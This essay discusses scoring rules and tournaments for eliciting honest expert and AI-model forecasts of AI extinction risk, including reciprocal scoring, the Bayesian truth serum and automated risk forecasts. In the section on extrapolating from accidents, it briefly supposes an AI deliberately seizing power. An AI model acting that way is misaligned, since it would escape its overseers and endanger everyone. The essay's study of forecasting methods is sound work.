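| Importance of matching (π) relative to the truth (α) | Weight on the signal | Forecast after a 4% signal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 3.00% |
| Equal | 0.33 | 2.67% |
| Nine times as great | 0.09 | 2.18% |

Karger and colleagues suggest larger prizes to make forecasters work harder. But when the prior is informative, larger prizes also make them shade their forecasts more.

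Their main defence is that large teams should discuss the question freely, so that little information stays private. They give the example of a forecaster who has read an untranslated article in an uncommon language. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%, so the forecaster can safely use it. The same defence works in the growth example, where a team that pools 50 independent signals should give their average a weight of 0.98, and will give it 0.96 if its members care equally about matching and the truth.

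Pooling helps much less when people disagree because of their priors. An expert who believes the risk of extinction is 20%, but expects the other panel to say 1%, does best by answering 1% if they care only about the prize and 10.5% if they care equally about the truth. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters have no reason to expect bias from a panel with a strong record. That is reasonable for elections or oil prices, but no record shows which experts are biased about extinction.

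Karger and colleagues also suggest making forecasters contribute visibly to team discussions, to discourage laziness. They suggest hiding who is on which team so that friends can't coordinate their answers.

### How well did it work?

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people online to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They told one randomly chosen group that $100 prizes would go to the most accurate forecasters, another that the prizes would go to those closest to a panel of superforecasters, and a control group that the winners would be drawn at random. Typical members of the first two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did better than the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the group scored on outcomes did slightly better than the group scored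 against the panel.

The superforecasters on the panel, however, were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes, so participants who tried to match them were matching people who were trying to be accurate. With extinction, each panel could only try to match the other. The experiment therefore shows that the method can work when the panel has some reason to predict the real outcome.

In a second study, two teams, each with about a dozen strong forecasters, estimated how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams had no contact but ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. Across both teams, the median forecast for deaths in 2020 was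 280,000, but the true figure was almost 379,000. Scoring forecasters against one another therefore did not protect them from a shared error.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. Over four stages, they refined their forecasts in teams and wrote out their reasons, with prizes for good explanations.

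Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, report these estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lower quarter at or below | Median | Upper quarter at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments. If the scoring had pulled everyone strongly toward one answer, the gap should have narrowed. Participants may have cared more about stating their views than about the prize, or each side may have expected to be compared mainly with its own members.

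Some participants may still have felt pressure to give a respectable number. The background reading on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of them 5%. One participant, who put the risk of extinction at 22%, suspected that others saw 10% as the doomer position and didn't want to sound even crazier. Reciprocal scoring can also reward such caution, because a number that everyone has read is a good guess at what others will say.

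Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the tournament's published medians could become a focal point for future forecasters. A forecaster paid for matching the next panel could look up those medians, 3% and 0.38%, instead of studying AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth about extinction, because so little evidence bears on it.

The superforecasters who scored in the top fifth on reciprocal scoring gave a median probability of AI extinction of about 0.09%, well below the 0.38% for all superforecasters. But reciprocal scoring can favour people with typical opinions, even if they know no more about AI than anyone else. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so someone who shares the panel's majority view will find its median easier to predict. The lower figure may not mean that the best forecasters thought extinction least likely.

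### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

In 2004, Drazen Prelec proposed a method called the *Bayesian truth serum*, which rewards people for giving answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the group will give each possible answer. The score for an answer is

ln(actual share / average predicted share)

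The average is a geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n predictions. People also earn points for accurate predictions, so they have a reason to predict carefully.

Suppose a survey asks a large group of experts whether the risk of extinction is "high" or "low". Before considering their own evidence, they all think the evidence available to the field is equally likely to be alarming or reassuring. If it is alarming, 40% of them will privately conclude "high", compared with only 10% if it is reassuring.

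An expert who concludes "high" treats that conclusion as a sign that the evidence is alarming. This expert puts the chance that the evidence is alarming at 80% and predicts that 34% of colleagues will say "high". An expert who concludes "low" puts the same chance at 40% and predicts that 22% of colleagues will say "high". If everyone answers honestly, the scores are as follows.

| | Alarming evidence | Reassuring evidence |
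|---|---|---|
| Share who say "high" | 40% | 10% |
| Average prediction of that share | 26% | 23% |
| Score for saying "high" | +0.42 | −0.83 |
| Score for saying "low" | −0.20 | +0.16 |

An expert who privately concludes "high" can expect to score +0.17 for saying so and −0.12 for saying "low". One who concludes "low" can expect +0.02 for saying so and −0.33 for saying "high". The expert who concludes "high" therefore does best by being honest, even though they are sure to be in the minority. A reward for agreeing with the majority would have led that expert to say "low".

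The example works only if the group is large enough that one person's answer barely changes the averages. The experts must also share a common prior, so that they agree on what each kind of evidence would lead the field to conclude and differ only because of what they have seen themselves. Given the kind of evidence, their private conclusions must be independent of one another. Honesty is then an equilibrium, but not the only one, because everyone would earn the same scores if they all said "high" when they meant "low" and vice versa.

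A common prior is a strong assumption to make about experts who disagree about whether the world can change quickly. Suppose someone who believes "low" has heard that colleagues are more worried than most people realise, and so thinks there is an 80% chance that the 40% figure applies. This person can now expect +0.17 for saying "high", although their own opinion has not changed. The method removes the reward for siding with the majority but rewards people for spotting opinions that others underestimate.

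Published surveys could also weaken the reward for honesty. If everyone already knows that 25% of experts will say "high", everyone predicts 25%, both answers score zero, and nobody gains from honesty. Even honest answers would repeat any mistake that all the experts share.

Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Frank and others, which found that the method made people more honest in online surveys. They also describe a variant called choice-matching, in which a person's score depends partly on how well others who gave the same answer predicted the group's answers. In the example, a worried expert who pretended to believe "low" would share the score of people predicting 22%, even though the expert thinks 34% is a better guess. An expert with a public reputation may need a larger reward than an anonymous survey participant, because an honest answer can harm them more.

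### Judging experts on nearer questions

Experts who make claims about 2100 can also forecast AI's abilities next year, and an audience could trust those who do well. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared the forecasts with those outcomes. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Participants' short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how likely they thought the long-run catastrophes were.

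Neither group expected AI to advance as fast as it did. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI did reach that level by then. Across that and three other tests of AI, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so the experts' advantage on AI did not come from being better at forecasting technology in general.

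One success is easy to overinterpret. An audience that trusted the two groups equally at first and updated only on the Olympiad would give the experts 79% of the weight. Its estimate of the extinction risk, a weighted average of the two medians, would rise from 1.7% to 2.4%. If it updated on all 38 questions, the weights would stay about equal. Audiences and experts could therefore each choose the questions that favoured their side.

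The lack of correlation is also weak evidence. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that predicted no change, partly because many of the questions concerned rare events or slow trends. Such questions may not separate skilled forecasters from lucky ones.

More recent checks also show that most forecasters underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with the results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months. The scenario *AI 2027*, which described AI advancing to superintelligence during 2027, predicted faster progress than occurred too. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*,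 estimated that progress on its measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as they had forecast, and later revised the estimate to about 75%.

These results weaken the case for dismissing the danger on the grounds that progress is slow, but they do not settle how dangerous AI is. The sceptics and worried experts in Rosenberg and colleagues' study disagreed mainly about what would happen after AI outperformed people, which mathematics competitions do not test.

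### Does forecasting skill transfer?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that someone may be well calibrated on precise questions about the next few years but badly calibrated on vague questions about the distant future. AI researchers know about AI but may be poor forecasters, while superforecasters are good at forecasting but may know little about AI. There is no evidence on how to weigh the two kinds of expertise against each other.

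Narayanan and Kapoor argue that rare events make this problem worse, because overestimating a tiny risk barely worsens an ordinary score. Suppose one forecaster gives 1% to events whose true chance is one in a million, and another gives the correct figure. Each time such an event fails to happen, the first forecaster's squared-error penalty is only 0.0001 larger than the second's. If the first then says 65% and the second says 60% about an ordinary event that does happen, the first's penalty is 0.0375 smaller, which offsets 375 of those mistakes. In a similar thought experiment, Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that identifying the better forecaster with 95% confidence would take about a trillion forecasts with squared errors, and about a hundred million with a logarithmic rule.

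They add that the logarithmic rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens, and suggest that an unsure forecaster should therefore report the upper end of their range. But this overstates the incentive. A forecaster evenly torn between 1% and one in a million gets the best expected score under that rule by reporting the average, about 0.5%, which is also the honest answer.

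Scoring near-term forecasts would also give experts who want to influence policy a reason to forecast next year's AI carefully, because a good record would make their extinction estimates more credible. But nobody would score those estimates, so the experts could still distort them, and their good record would make the distortion more persuasive. If only the best record attracted attention, they would also have the incentives of a contest.

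### Smaller disasters and automated forecasts

Accidents and attacks involving AI seem more relevant to the question of extinction than test results do. Harford describes the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a project in which AI models forecast harms ranging from the loss of £1 billion or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of the world's population. He points out that we can observe the smaller losses and might learn something from them about the larger ones.

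The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the project in September. The project takes the median forecast of four leading models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. The table shows the models' estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least 10% of people, beside those of a panel of human experts who answered a similar question in May and June.

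| Deadline | AI models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Harford puts the figure below 5%, perhaps because the forecasts change from week to week. The models' estimate for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, to about 0.7%, under the assumption that AI would advance faster than forecast over the next six months.

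According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model does its own research and submits a short rationale with its main sources. Models have no careers to protect, so they lack the usual motive for shading their forecasts, but they may repeat distortions in the human writing they learned from. The companies that train them also have a commercial interest in how dangerous AI seems.

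AI forecasters are now about as good as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters finished slightly ahead of a team of the ten best AI systems, by a margin that could easily have been chance. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on less conventional questions.

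The smaller harms offer a partial check, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also describes asking its human experts about one. But to extrapolate from small disasters to large ones, forecasters need to know how quickly disasters become rarer as they grow, and nobody has a theory of this for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor note that astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics.

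Suppose AI accidents that kill a thousand people happen once a decade. If each tenfold increase in deaths makes an accident half as frequent, one that kills a tenth of humanity should happen about every 600 years. If each tenfold increase makes it a quarter as frequent, it should happen about every 36,000 years. Two experts could forecast the thousand-death accidents equally well and still differ by a factor of 60 on how often the catastrophe would happen. A few accidents of intermediate size would help show which expert was right, but an AI that deliberately seized power might not fit a pattern based on accidents.

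### Names, first impressions and reasons

The easiest remedies change only what experts disclose. Anonymity protects someone who fears looking like a crank, but it also removes credit for a careful answer. Even when anonymous, experts with a well-known p(doom) may just repeat it, as many economists do with their published forecasts. Anonymity may work better for questions about past conduct. Seven of Karger and colleagues' forecasters admitted in an anonymous survey that they had not always reported their beliefs, something they had little reason to volunteer under their own names.

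Experts could also publish both an independent impression and a figure adjusted for other people's views, as Hinton did. Readers could then average the independent impressions without counting the same opinion several times, and use the adjusted figures to see how much each expert trusts the others. The method works best if experts record their independent impressions before they see anyone else's. In their study of COVID-19 policies, Karger and colleagues had forecasters work alone for four days before they could use the message boards and see the group's forecasts. This limits copying within the exercise, but not the influence of estimates that experts have already read elsewhere. Because both figures are public, an expert could also exaggerate the independent one to seem original and use the adjusted one to seem sensible.

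A more direct approach is for experts to publish their evidence, so that the audience no longer has to infer it from a single number and colleagues can use it without copying the conclusion. Some errors also become visible without any outcome. One tournament participant recalled teammates who thought an event more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible.

Tournament participants often gave speculative reasons for their forecasts. Some imagined that AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster, accidentally wiping out humanity, while others thought it might leave Earth alone and look for resources in space. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the forecasters had no special knowledge that made their guesses better than anyone else's. They also argue that governments owe the public an explanation for costly policies, which a probability alone cannot provide. Readers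 who saw the forecasters' reasons could at least judge how much weight to give the numbers.

Experts should publish the exact wording of the question too. When the tournament's organisers surveyed the public, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% in one format and 1 in 15 million in another, which asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. A difference that large could outweigh any distortion caused by reputation.

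Rewarding good reasons revives some of the earlier problems. Prizes for persuasive explanations encourage experts to argue well, but not necessarily to report their doubts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose rewarding forecasters for predicting how insightful their peers will find an explanation, as well as what probabilities those peers will give. This would help identify arguments that other careful people respect. But if most judges share a blind spot, a forecaster earns the reward by predicting that they will dismiss the argument that exposes it.
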